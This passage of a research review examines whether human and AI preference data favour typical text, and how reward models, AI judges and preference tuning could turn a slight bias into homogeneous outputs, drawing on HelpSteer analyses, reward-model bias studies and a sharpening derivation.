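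If annotators' tastes follow an inverted U, they may favour either the more or the less typical response, depending on where the responses they see fall relative to the peak. They would tend to choose a slightly odd joke over a trite one, but they would also choose an odd joke over a baffling one, and in that case the odd joke is the more typical choice.

### How ratings vary with probability

Ratings of generated text also rise and then fall as the text becomes more probable. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) asked 146 crowd workers to rate 100 passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Each passage had 30 tokens, and their probabilities varied widely. Ratings improved as the total log-probability rose to about −58, or −1.9 per token, and got worse beyond that. The team called this decline the likelihood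 trap.

Their examples suggest why. One prompt was a complaint that a company had changed its phone menu. A continuation that collapsed into random names and letters had a log-probability of −229. A sensible one, about the company using the menu as an excuse, had a log-probability of −86, and one that mostly repeated the prompt had −23.

This curve resembles Berlyne's but probably has different causes. The least probable passages were often nonsense and the most probable were often repetitive, so the ratings are weak evidence of which competent responses readers prefer. More than 99% of the text GPT-2 produced by ordinary sampling was on the rising part of the curve, where more probable text got better ratings. Readers with no preference for familiarity could produce that pattern by marking down broken text. The same problem affects the tests on preference data.

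### The HelpSteer test

Zhang and colleagues' main test in *Verbalized Sampling* used an NVIDIA dataset described in *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023). A single model with 43 billion parameters wrote four responses to each of about 10,000 prompts. About 200 contractors in the United States scored the responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They scored each response separately rather than choosing between responses.

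Zhang and colleagues created the comparisons afterwards. They paired responses to the same prompt that had equal correctness scores, which gave 6,874 pairs. They then calculated each response's average log-probability per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, and fitted this version of the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A scores higher than B on helpfulness) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (t_A − t_B)))

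Here t_A and t_B are the typicality of the two responses, and α (alpha) is the weight of typicality. If α is 0, typicality makes no difference. The team also fitted the model to all 28,283 pairs, including those whose responses differed in correctness, with the difference in correctness as a second predictor.

| Base model | Pairs | α | Odds multiplied by, per standard deviation | Gain in probability from −1 to +1 standard deviation |
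|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Equal correctness | 0.57 | 1.42 | 17 points |
| GLM 4.5 | Equal correctness | 0.65 | 1.47 | 19 points |
| Llama 3.1 405B | All, adjusted for correctness | 0.46 | 1.80 | 28 points |
| GLM 4.5 | All, adjusted for correctness | 0.49 | 1.83 | 29 points |

The standard errors are between 0.05 and 0.07, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Odds of 1.42 to 1 mean that a response one standard deviation more typical than its rival has about a 59% chance of scoring higher. The gain of 17 points compares this with the 41% chance for a response one standard deviation less typical than its rival. The tendency is clear, but it leaves most of the variation in helpfulness unexplained. It also applies only to pairs with different helpfulness scores, because a tie has no winner to predict.

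The regression also measures typicality differently from the paper's theory. The theory adds a typicality term to the reward based on a response's total log-probability, but the regression uses the average log-probability per token. If two responses have 100 tokens each, a coefficient of 0.57 on the average corresponds to 0.0057 on the total. The estimate supports the direction of the proposed bias, but using it unchanged in the theory's formula would greatly exaggerate the bias.

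### Four more datasets

Zhang and colleagues then took 2,500 pairs from each of four other datasets and counted how often five base models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, assigned the preferred response a higher probability than the other. The rate was 4 to 12 percentage points above 50%, and was generally higher for larger models.

People did not label all the data, although the paper attributes this to human annotators. They labelled TL;DR, which contains summaries of Reddit posts, and HelpSteer2. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, so a preference for typical text there is at most indirect evidence about human readers. Zhang and colleagues describe the labelling of the fourth dataset, Skywork Preference, as hybrid. According to *Skywork-Reward* (2024), its roughly 80,000 pairs include 7,221 human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer2, so the two datasets overlap.

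This check also cannot match responses on correctness, the main safeguard of the HelpSteer test, because most of the datasets do not have separate correctness scores. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) report a correlation of 0.94 between correctness and helpfulness. The preferred response in that dataset is therefore usually the more accurate one, and a good base model will often assign accurate statements a higher probability than errors. That could also explain why larger models gave higher rates, since they have learned more facts. The four datasets show that typicality and preference are correlated in several kinds of data, but provide little evidence about preferences between equally good responses.

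### Equal correctness is not equal quality

The HelpSteer test is the stronger evidence, but two responses matched on correctness can still differ in quality. One may be harder to follow, contradict itself or drift from the question. Annotators would rightly find it less helpful, and a base model would probably assign it a lower probability. Wang and colleagues, who created HelpSteer, themselves used typicality as a measure of quality. They measured coherence by perplexity under a base model (the exponential of the negative average log-probability per token).

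Zhang and colleagues could have added HelpSteer's coherence scores to their regression, but the published specification has no term for coherence or length. Across the whole dataset, coherence had a correlation of 0.63 with helpfulness, and correctness had a correlation of 0.85. Correctness alone explained about 72.7% of the variance in helpfulness, and adding the contractors' scores for coherence, complexity and verbosity raised this only to 73.0%. Including those three scores in the regression would therefore probably not have removed the typicality effect.

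The scores are too noisy to settle the matter, though. HelpSteer had only one annotator per response. HelpSteer2 adapted the same guidelines and used at least three, which made it possible to measure agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the first round, agreement was 0.47 for correctness and only 0.17 for coherence. Two HelpSteer responses that each scored 3 for correctness may therefore differ in accuracy. If the more accurate one is also more probable and its helpfulness score reflects its accuracy, the difference in helpfulness will appear in the regression as an effect of typicality.

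Annotators are more likely to prefer conventional text because a language model wrote all the responses. An improbable passage from a model may be a mistake, whereas a good writer chooses one deliberately. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this difference by asking professional writers to judge short expressions in *New Yorker* stories and in stories on the same subjects by two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2. They measured novelty by how rarely an expression's word sequences occurred in the models' training data. More novel expressions were less likely to make sense in context in the models' stories, but novelty made no difference in the human stories.

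The HelpSteer figures support the same conclusion. α is smaller for all pairs than for the matched pairs, but the odds per standard deviation are larger. This can happen only if differences in typicality are more spread out across all pairs than across the matched pairs, and the published numbers imply about twice the spread. Responses that differ in correctness therefore tend to differ more in typicality too, as one would expect if many of the improbable responses are simply worse.

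The kind of task also matters. Many HelpSteer prompts ask for a summary or rewrite of a supplied document, or an answer based on it. A response that stays close to the document's wording is easy for a base model to predict and also likely to be faithful, so annotators who reward faithfulness would appear to reward typicality. The hypothesis matters most for tasks such as choosing between two jokes about coffee, where there is no document to be faithful to.

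Length is another possible confound. Response length correlated with helpfulness at 0.20 in HelpSteer and 0.08 in HelpSteer2. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also found a consistent but modest length bias in human preferences, and concluded that no single feature could reliably separate chosen from rejected responses. Length probably explains part of the typicality effect, whose odds ratio of 1.42 per standard deviation is roughly equivalent to a correlation of 0.19. To explain all of it, length would have to correlate almost perfectly with typicality, assuming length is related to helpfulness in the matched pairs as it is in the whole dataset.

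Length is hard to separate from quality, even in an experiment designed to do so. In the original comparisons of *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer output was also the better one 99.3% of the time, and annotators preferred the better output 66.9% of the time. The researchers then reversed the lengths and collected 300 more judgements from 12 of the same annotators. They estimate the effect of length as half the change in preference. If the share choosing the better output fell from 70% to 60%, for example, length would account for 5 of the original 20 points above chance and quality for the other 15. But the paper warns that a longer output may contain more useful analysis, and that rewriting it to a target length may change its quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) similarly says that removing the advantage of length in training can also remove useful information.

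The association between typicality and helpfulness in HelpSteer is real, and the contractors' other scores probably can't fully account for it. But some of it almost certainly reflects differences in quality that those scores didn't capture, so the coefficient is better read as an upper estimate of the bias in this dataset than as a measurement of it.

### An experiment that would isolate the bias

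A better test would deliberately make one response more typical than the other. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) is about AI judges, but its method is useful here. It starts with pairs that people have already compared and changes one irrelevant attribute while preserving the response's quality. For every bias except length, it also excludes pairs in which one response is more than twice as long as the other.

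To test for typicality bias, researchers could ask skilled writers to produce several versions of each response. The versions would have the same facts and structure and nearly the same length, but their phrasing or imagery would range from expected to surprising. The researchers would confirm this order using at least two base models. Annotators would then see two versions in random order and choose the one they preferred, as they do when they produce training data. If they had no typicality bias, they would choose the more typical version half the time. Using several levels of typicality would also show whether preference peaks at a middle level (an inverted U), which a comparison of two levels could miss.

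Checking that the versions are equally good is the hard part. If the people who check them also prefer familiar text, they will score an unusual version as less coherent and remove it from the experiment. The remaining pairs would then understate the bias. Factual checks and comprehension questions would be safer than general quality ratings, because they test whether a reader understood the text without relying on whether the reader liked it. These checks would not be enough for jokes and poems, whose quality depends mostly on whether readers like them. For those, the best option might be to show some readers an unusual style repeatedly beforehand. If they then liked it more, familiarity would be the likely cause.

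Human writers matter because models have trouble producing text that is unusual but sound. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* tried to isolate predictability in a follow-up using stories from Zephyr, a small open model. The methods that made the stories less predictable also broke some of them, and no clean comparison met the quality standard the researchers had set in advance.

If the bias were as strong as HelpSteer suggests, the experiment would need about 240 independent choices to have an 80% chance of detecting a 59% preference for the more typical version. Detecting a 52% preference with the same probability would take nearly 5,000. A bias that small could still matter, because preference tuning can magnify it.

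### Choosing among designs

Some evidence comes from outside chat data. In *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations*, Chen and Jiao (2026) showed 50 people sets of eight posters and asked which they liked most. Despite the title, the researchers made the posters by hand so that they could control how much the designs varied. They arranged the posters for each theme on a scale from −3 (sparse) to +3 (busy) and always included two designs they counted as central.

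In the high-variance sets, which covered the whole scale, participants chose one of the two central posters on 56% of trials, well above the 25% expected by chance with eight posters. The figure for the low-variance sets was 34%, but it is hard to interpret or compare with the 56%. The paper states that only two posters counted as central, yet the published list for those sets places four of the eight at the centre of the scale. If all four counted, 34% would be below the 50% expected by chance. If only two counted, some votes would have gone to the other two central posters instead.

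That preference may still have little to do with familiarity. The central posters were also moderately complex, and people may dislike very sparse and very busy posters, as Berlyne's curve predicts. Chen and Jiao also mention the compromise effect, a tendency to choose an option because it lies between the others. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by showing people only the posters from 0 to +3 and checking whether their favourite moved with the middle of the set.

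The compromise effect needs at least three options, so it could influence annotators who rank four or more responses at once, as the InstructGPT labelers did, but not those who compare only two. The study supports the general idea that people avoid extremes when they choose, but it does not show that they prefer text to which a base model assigns high probability.

### Expert and lay readers

If annotators do favour familiar writing, hiring people who read and write for a living might help. Saakyan and colleagues' study suggests that experts value novelty, but only when the expression also makes sense. Their 26 writers made 8,618 judgements. An expression counted as creative if a writer found that it was original and made sense both alone and in context. Each standard deviation of novelty roughly doubled the odds that a writer would judge an expression creative (odds ratio 1.96). Yet in about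 91% of judgements on the most novel quarter of expressions, the writers did not find the expression creative, and about a quarter of the creative expressions were less novel than average.

A writer praised the expression "Even when you're here, you're not here", which had low novelty, for showing a narrator's emotional distance from his partner. GPT-5's description of a whisper "that embarrassed the chairs" was highly novel, but a writer judged that it didn't fit the passage. Experts who reject such a phrase are not showing a bias towards convention. A reward that simply favoured improbable text would encourage more phrases like it.

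Ordinary readers don't seem to dislike creativity either. *HelpSteer* reports that in Open Assistant, a dataset rated by volunteers, quality had a correlation of 0.34 with creativity and −0.10 with humour. These ratings cover all kinds of requests, and humour doesn't usually improve an answer about, for example, tax. They also measure what volunteers considered creative, which may differ from text to which a base model assigns low probability.

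None of the evidence directly compares experts and lay readers on the same pairs. Consumer research suggests that experts may not always be keener on novelty, since the people who favoured moderate departures from expectations in Peracchio and Tybout's study were those with little knowledge. But judging soft drinks is different from judging short stories, and a contractor who reads hundreds of chatbot answers may become an expert in that genre and tire of its conventions.

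Annotation guidelines may matter as much as expertise. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) assembled 317 million real judgements on 2.8 million texts, including editors' selections, prizes and readers' votes. They tried to predict these judgements from written criteria and, separately, with a model trained on the texts and judgements. The criteria fell furthest short of the model in peer review and creative writing, and they tended to fall short where work was novel, clear or surprising. Readers' votes were the hardest to capture in written criteria, and expert selections were the easiest.

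The researchers also found that emphasising written criteria shifted predicted preferences away from what the criteria did not capture. The five properties in HelpSteer's guidelines do not include originality, so an annotator who follows them closely has little reason to reward a surprising answer, even one they would enjoy outside work. Some of the apparent human preference for conventional text could therefore come from the instructions.

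### What the candidates allow annotators to choose

Annotators can reward unusual answers only as often as the model produces them. Suppose 2% of a model's coffee jokes are of a strange kind that most people would love. If the developer samples two jokes per request, only about 4% of the pairs will include one. With four jokes per request, about 8% of the sets will. The dataset can therefore contain very little evidence that people like the strange jokes. The lack of comparisons would not train the model to avoid these jokes, but it would limit how much training could make them more common.

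HelpSteer narrowed the choice of responses further by using a single model and sampling only from its most likely tokens, up to a cumulative probability of 80%. As a result, annotators rarely had the chance to reward an answer that was both excellent and improbable. HelpSteer2 used several generations of models, and people wrote 5.9% of its responses.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries using everyday requests, such as help with a wedding toast or advice on talking to one's mother. Each request came with the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and three others that the researchers selected to express different values. They used two scales from the World Values Survey, one running from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival values, which emphasise security, to self-expression.

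People within each country varied widely on both scales, but when 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their average scores fell on the secular and self-expressive side. The researchers calculated that this range matched only 41% of people's preference scores. A typical set of four answers sampled separately from one model had a 15% chance of including at least one traditional answer and a 30% chance of including one that expressed survival values. Raising the temperature did not reliably help, because the answers often expressed the same values in different words.

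A simple change to the prompt helped. The team asked one model to write four answers together that represented diverse values. They call this negatively correlated sampling because including one kind of answer makes another of that kind less likely. The chance of finding a traditional answer rose to 60%, and that of finding a survival-oriented one to 53%.

They then tested whether the wider choice made preferences easier to learn. GPT-4o picked the answers that best expressed a chosen value, and the team used these picks to train Llama models by SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. GPT-4o also compared the trained models with the originals. Models trained on separately sampled answers won about half the comparisons, so they had learned almost nothing. Those trained on the deliberately varied answers won around 70–90%. Varied answers from one model worked much better than separately sampled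 answers from 21 models.

GPT-4o applied the same standard in every version of this experiment, so the failure came from the candidate answers, not the judging. A narrow pool of candidates can therefore keep a model's answers narrow even if annotators have no typicality bias, but it doesn't explain how the pool became narrow. The team used the method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of more than 233,000 human comparisons. The first set of answers in each conversation contains three deliberately varied answers and a default one.

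The survey also contains a result that could support the typicality hypothesis. People chose the default Llama answer from four options 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. The main analysis, which produced the 41% figure, excludes these choices. The default may have been chosen so often because it was the most conventional answer, or because the other three, which the model had written to express particular values, answered an ordinary question less naturally. The researchers did not measure how probable the four answers were under a base model, so the survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

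## Whether reward models and AI judges favour conventional text

The second premise is that reward models learn the annotators' preference for typical text and score typical responses higher. If annotators choose the more typical of two equally good jokes 59% of the time, a reward model that matches their choices exactly will score that joke about 0.36 higher, by the Bradley-Terry formula. In practice, the gap will be smaller if the comparisons are too few or too noisy for the model to learn the preference, and larger if typical responses in the data also tend to be more accurate, because the model can then use typicality as a stand-in for accuracy. Some of the gap may exist before the model trains on any comparisons, since reward models start out as pretrained language models.

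### One-word answers

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied how reward models score single-token responses. They used ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all built on Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3 models. They gave each model the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in its vocabulary as the answer, about 128,000 tokens for Llama and 256,000 for Gemma. They repeated this with questions about the best and the worst thing ever, and tested whether words that are more frequent in English received higher scores.

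| Question | Models that scored frequent words higher | The same, after controlling for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Controlling for sentiment matters because positive words may be more common in English and are also good answers to the first two questions, so frequent words would score well there even if frequency itself had no effect. For most models, the effect of frequency on "best" disappears once sentiment is held constant. Good answers to the third question are negative words, so sentiment should work against frequency, yet eight models still favoured common words. Christian and colleagues compare this to the mere-exposure effect in people and suggest that the base model's probabilities carry over into the reward. Another possibility is that reward models represent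 rare words poorly and score them low for that reason.

Scoring the whole vocabulary makes the results independent of which answers a model happens to generate. But a normal response has hundreds of tokens, and a reward model scores the finished text instead of adding up scores for its words, so a preference for common words in one-word answers may not carry over to conventional essays. Frequency also differs from typicality, which depends on the question.

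Some of the highest scores went to text that is far from typical. One Gemma-based model had "felicity" and "sonder" among its highest-scoring answers. When Christian and colleagues used a search algorithm to find longer high-scoring answers, many were ungrammatical and emojis were common. A base model would assign most such strings a very low probability, so typicality cannot be the only influence on the score.

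The same study compared the reward models with volunteers on the website EloEverything, who had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts from Wikipedia. The rank correlation averaged 0.29 between a reward model and the volunteers, and 0.55 between two reward models. The volunteers ranked the universe first, while the reward models put it around 320th on average, and five of the ten put "unconditional love" first. If different developers used these reward models to train language models, the language models would tend to converge on answers that people don't especially favour. However, the volunteers were not a representative sample, and they saw pictures as well as words. The ten reward models also came from only two families of base models, so they were likely to agree with one another more than a broader set would.

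### What comes from the base model

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a reward model's scoring comes from its base model. They trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same comparisons and settings. The Llama versions ranked words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", higher than the Gemma versions did, while the Gemma versions ranked words about relationships, such as "love" and "family", higher. The probabilities that the pretrained models assigned to these words already differed in the same way.

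The gap narrowed over about the first third of reward training, then stopped narrowing. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to overcome most of the difference between the reward models built on Llama and Gemma. A reward model built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that much training.

This gives the second premise some support, because if part of the reward reflects what the base model finds probable, reward models could favour typical text even if the annotators did not. However, the experiment measured differences between base models, and those differences would make Llama-based and Gemma-based assistants less alike. It would not detect a preference for typical text that all base models share.

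Two studies of whole responses found weak effects of the same kind. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test of reward models' accuracy, found that reward models rank responses from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) scored 4,800 responses to real chatbot requests with five reward models. They also measured how probable each response was under a given language model compared with the median of nine others. The correlation between this measure and the reward averaged about 0.1 in size and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. It could be positive or negative, so responses in some models' styles received lower rewards.

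Subtracting the median removes what the language models share, which is how common a response is in general. Fein and colleagues did this to isolate each model's particular style. But the typicality hypothesis is about the shared part, so a small correlation in what remains is weak evidence for or against it.

### Lists, jargon and length

The evidence that reward models learn habits of presentation is much stronger. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and excessive agreement with the user. For each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite answers to 100 questions to strengthen the feature. GPT-4o then rewrote each result to remove the feature, so that both versions in a pair were GPT-4o rewrites. Three people judged each pair, and four reward models scored it.

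The reward models disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4% of pairs, and on more than half of the pairs about jargon and vagueness. Across the five features, a feature's presence had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. Lists were the exception, as people liked them too and the reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of those pairs.

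The training data offers a partial explanation. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, on which all four reward models were trained. When only one response in a pair contained a list, that response was preferred 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The paper describes these preferences as human choices, but the collection mixes human and AI labels.

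The test counts only which version the reward model scores higher and ignores the size of the gap, so its results don't show that the model strengthened the 54.4% preference in the data. A reward model that copied a 54.4% preference for jargon perfectly would score the jargon version about 0.18 higher in every pair that differed only in jargon. The test would count this as a 100% preference.

The reward models' preferences differed from people's on most of the jargon pairs, which faithful copying cannot explain. In ordinary data, technical vocabulary probably tends to accompany knowledgeable answers. A reward model can learn that association and apply it even where the jargon adds nothing. It could learn to score typical text highly in the same way, because typicality is associated with accuracy and coherence. Jargon is a poor example of conventional text, though, since most readers would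 find the plain version more familiar.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) showed in *From Lists to Emojis* that a small amount of data can create such a preference. They removed every response with lists or bold text from a dataset labelled by GPT-4 and trained a reward model on the rest. They then added a few pairs in which the responses differed only in formatting and the formatted one was always marked as better.

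| Added pairs, as a share of the dataset | List version scores higher | Bold version scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61% |
| 0.35% | 74% | 66% |
| 0.7% | 77.5% | 88% |

The added pairs were probably so effective because only the formatting could explain the label, and nothing in the rest of the data contradicted that explanation. In real preference data, typicality varies along with quality, length and subject matter, so a reward model may learn a weak preference for typical text less readily than a weak preference for bold type.

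These preferences also depend on how developers prepare the data. Fein and colleagues gave reward models arithmetic problems with a short correct answer, a padded correct answer and a wrong answer. An older reward model was better at recognising correct answers when they were padded. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to remove the preference for length, overcorrected and sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one. All five reward models penalised doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%, which suggests that reward models do favour one convention, a confident tone.

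A shared format can make answers more alike even if a reward model has no preference for typical ideas. Suppose a model knows ten good ways to spend a free afternoon and is equally likely to suggest any of them. If each answer offers one suggestion, two answers will match 10% of the time. If a preference for lists leads the model to offer five suggestions per answer, two answers will share 2.5 on average, and 99.6% of pairs will share at least one. The advice becomes more similar across readers even though each reader gets more ideas. Embedding similarity may rise further because the answers share headings and short, upbeat phrases. A rise in similarity after preference tuning is therefore not evidence of typicality bias unless researchers also measure the ideas themselves.

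### When people's tastes differ

A reward model gives each response one score, although people may disagree about how good the response is. The second half of *Artificial Hivemind* examined this problem. For each of 50 open-ended queries, Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 15 responses and 25 people compare each of 10 pairs of responses, which produced 18,750 ratings and 12,500 comparisons. People often disagreed, and on some pairs their votes were split almost evenly among all the options.

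Jiang and colleagues compared average human ratings with scores from six reward models, ratings from four AI judges, and the probabilities that 56 language models assigned to the responses. All three measures matched human ratings less closely when the responses were of similar quality, and when people disagreed most about them. They conclude that reward models fail to give similar scores to answers that are equally good. Training could then push a model towards one of those answers even though the others are just as good.

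Part of this drop would occur even if the reward models were no worse at scoring those responses, because selecting responses of similar quality lowers the correlation. For example, suppose a reward model's errors vary as much as quality does across the full set. Its correlation with quality is then 0.71 on the full set, but 0.45 on a subset where quality varies half as much and the errors are the same size. The errors still matter in practice, because they determine which response scores highest when responses are about equally good.

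Differences in taste can also favour a conventional answer that is nobody's favourite. Suppose there are five odd coffee jokes, and the annotators divide into five equal groups that each love a different one. Everybody's second choice is the mugging joke. It wins 80% of the votes against each odd joke, so the Bradley-Terry formula puts its score 1.39 above each of theirs. A reward model that learned these votes perfectly would rank the mugging joke first.

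This would look like typicality bias in the data, but it results from pooling people with different tastes. The effect depends on conventional answers being widely acceptable second choices, which seems likely for jokes but needs evidence. Jiang and colleagues' data could provide some, because it includes how much people's opinions of each response varied and the response's probability under many language models.

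### AI judges and predictable text

AI judges now supply much of the preference data, and their preferences can differ from people's. In tests by Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with emojis in 87% of otherwise identical pairs, while human users' votes showed no preference for emojis.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024), an early study, linked AI judges' choices to the predictability of the replies. It used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare replies from two models. The researchers measured each reply's perplexity, or how unpredictable the text was to the judging model, and compared the judge's choices with those of the human voters. Perplexity affected the judge's choices more than people's in four of six models, all open models from around 2023. The same was true of several Llama 2 and Llama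 3 models that the team added later. For most of the judges, it made little difference whether they had written the reply themselves.

Comparing the judges with human voters partly accounts for quality, because people should have favoured predictable replies just as strongly if those replies were simply better. But a weak judge may favour fluent replies when it can't assess the content, and the analysis did not hold length constant. Wataoka and colleagues also could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, the judge with the strongest preference for its own replies. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its reply, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's.

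The team proposed that judges favour their own writing because it is more predictable to them. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with nine judges that scored answers against written criteria. On programming tasks, judges favoured their own answers even among the quarter of answers most predictable to them. The ratio was 1.48, where 1 means no self-preference. On health questions it was only 1.03. Predictability therefore does not fully explain self-preference, at least for code.

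*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) collected 100 stories by people and 100 by five language models, and had people and an AI judge rate them on 11 aspects of creativity. It found a strong bias in the judge's ratings, which *Is the Judge Its Twin?* describes as a preference for the style of AI writing over the unpredictability of human stories. Because these studies examined finished models, they cannot show whether such a preference came from pretraining or later tuning.

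### Judges before and after tuning

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* compared versions of two 7-billion-parameter model families from successive stages of training. The OLMo-2 family has four public versions: the base model and those released after SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The Zephyr family has a base model, an SFT version and a DPO version. Each of the seven models wrote 20 stories for each of ten prompts, such as one about the last phone call ever made.

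Each model then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. Base models can't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers showed each model two stories and the start of a sentence naming the better one, and read off the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. They averaged the results over both orders of presentation. For each judge, they fitted

p = a + b × (difference in surprise) + c × (difference in log length)

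where p is the probability that the judge picks the first story, and surprise is the average log-probability per token with its sign reversed. A negative b means that the judge favours the more predictable story when length is held constant. If tuning taught judges to favour predictable writing, b should become more negative at later stages.

| Judge | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
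| OLMo-2 | −0.057 | −0.048 | −0.064 | −0.069 |
| Zephyr | +0.024 | +0.023 | +0.076 | same as DPO |

The models' own stories became more predictable, but their judgements hardly changed. Surprise per token, measured by the other family's base model, fell by 7% to 9% for OLMo-2 and by about 24% for Zephyr. The two stories in an average pair judged by OLMo-2 differed in surprise by 0.40, and at that difference the change in slope from base to final amounts to about half a percentage point. Zephyr's judgements moved, if anything, away from predictable stories.

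With only ten prompts, the result is quite uncertain. The researchers estimated that tuning could have increased the preference for predictable stories by at most 2.7 points on an average pair and about 5 points on the pairs with the widest gap. In the HelpSteer data, people favoured a response by about 9 points when it was one standard deviation more typical than its rival. Tuning could therefore still have added a preference of the same kind, but a weaker one.

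The pairs also mixed stories from different stages of training. Later stories were more predictable, so a judge that favoured predictability would make many of the same choices as one that favoured later stories. When the researchers adjusted for stage among the longer stories, the slopes for two of the three tuned OLMo-2 judges changed sign. The judges also could not reliably tell when a story answered the wrong prompt.

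These results don't contradict Wataoka and colleagues, who compared finished judges with people and did not measure how judges changed during tuning. A judge could learn to favour predictable text in pretraining and keep the same preference after tuning. The OLMo-2 base model fits this explanation, since it was the only judge in the table whose slope clearly differed from zero, but Zephyr's base model does not. Neither study establishes how the larger models that label preference data behave. Researchers could test those models without access to their internal probabilities by using a separate base model to measure typicality, as the HelpSteer analysis did for human ratings.

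Tuning more clearly changed how the judges responded to length and word order. When asked which story was more creative, judges from both model families favoured longer stories more strongly after tuning. The researchers also checked whether each judge preferred a story to the same words in random order. Every judge passed when asked which text was better, but when asked which was more creative, both base models passed and all five tuned models failed. Zephyr's SFT version chose the scrambled text as more creative 87% of the time. Using such a judge to reward originality could train a model to write nonsense.

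## How optimisation turns a slight preference into a narrow set of answers

The third premise is that training amplifies the 59% preference for the more typical of two equally good jokes. If the reference model tells the two jokes equally often and β is 0.1, the formula for the ideal policy gives the more typical joke a share of about 97%. A model that told it 59% of the time would still seem varied.

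### From a typicality term to a sharper distribution

Zhang and colleagues, in *Verbalized Sampling*, begin by splitting the reward into parts:

r(y) = q(y) + α × log p₀(y) + ε

Here q(y) is the true quality of response y, p₀(y) is the probability that the reference model gives to the whole response, and α is the strength of the typicality bias. The noise term ε depends only on the prompt.

Substituting this reward into the formula for the ideal policy, p₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z, turns the sum into a product of three exponentials. The one for typicality is exp((α/β) × log p₀(y)), which is the same as p₀(y) raised to the power α/β. The one for noise is identical for every response to the prompt, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. This leaves

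p(y) = p₀(y)^γ × exp(q(y) / β) / Z′, with γ = 1 + α/β

where Z′ is the new rescaling constant. With no typicality bias, γ is 1 and the reference model's probabilities enter unchanged. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, and a smaller β increases the effect.

Suppose four coffee jokes are equally good, and the reference model tells them 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. The quality factor is then the same for all four. If α equals β, γ is 2, so the policy's probabilities are proportional to the squares of the reference model's, which are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01. Dividing each square by their total, 0.30, gives the new shares. The table shows the result for several values of γ.

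| γ | First joke | Second | Third | Fourth | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 3.6 |
| 1.03 | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 3.6 |
| 2 | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% | 2.9 |
| 3.9 | 72% | 23% | 5% | 0.3% | 2.1 |
| 6.7 | 87% | 13% | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.5 |

The jokes stay in the same order, but the gaps between them widen. As γ grows without limit, the probability of the first joke approaches 1. Zhang and colleagues compare this to lowering the temperature, and γ = 2 corresponds to a temperature of 0.5 applied to complete responses. Ordinary temperature acts on one token at a time, so raising it afterwards would not exactly reverse the change.

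The formula also treats each exact text as a separate response. Suppose the reference model tells the mugging joke half the time, always in the same words, and the cold brew joke half the time, in ten equally likely wordings. With γ = 2, the mugging joke's share rises from 50% to 91%, because squaring shrinks ten probabilities of 5% far more than one of 50%. Sharpening therefore favours jokes and phrases with a fixed wording over equally common ones whose wording varies.

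### Why the answers must be about equally good

If the jokes differ in quality, the factor exp(q(y) / β) no longer cancels, and a fairly small advantage in quality can outweigh typicality. Suppose γ = 2 and α and β are both 0.1. The fourth joke starts out a quarter as likely as the first, and the typicality bias makes it a sixteenth as likely. The two would be equally likely if the fourth joke's quality were 0.28 higher than the first's, a gap at which annotators with no typicality bias would prefer the fourth joke 57% of the time.

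Typicality bias therefore mainly decides between responses of similar quality. It should matter little for a question with one correct answer and a great deal for a request for a name or a joke, where many answers are about equally good. Zhang and colleagues restrict their result to responses of equal quality, but note that approximate equality is enough. They also exclude nonsense, which a well-trained policy would seldom produce.

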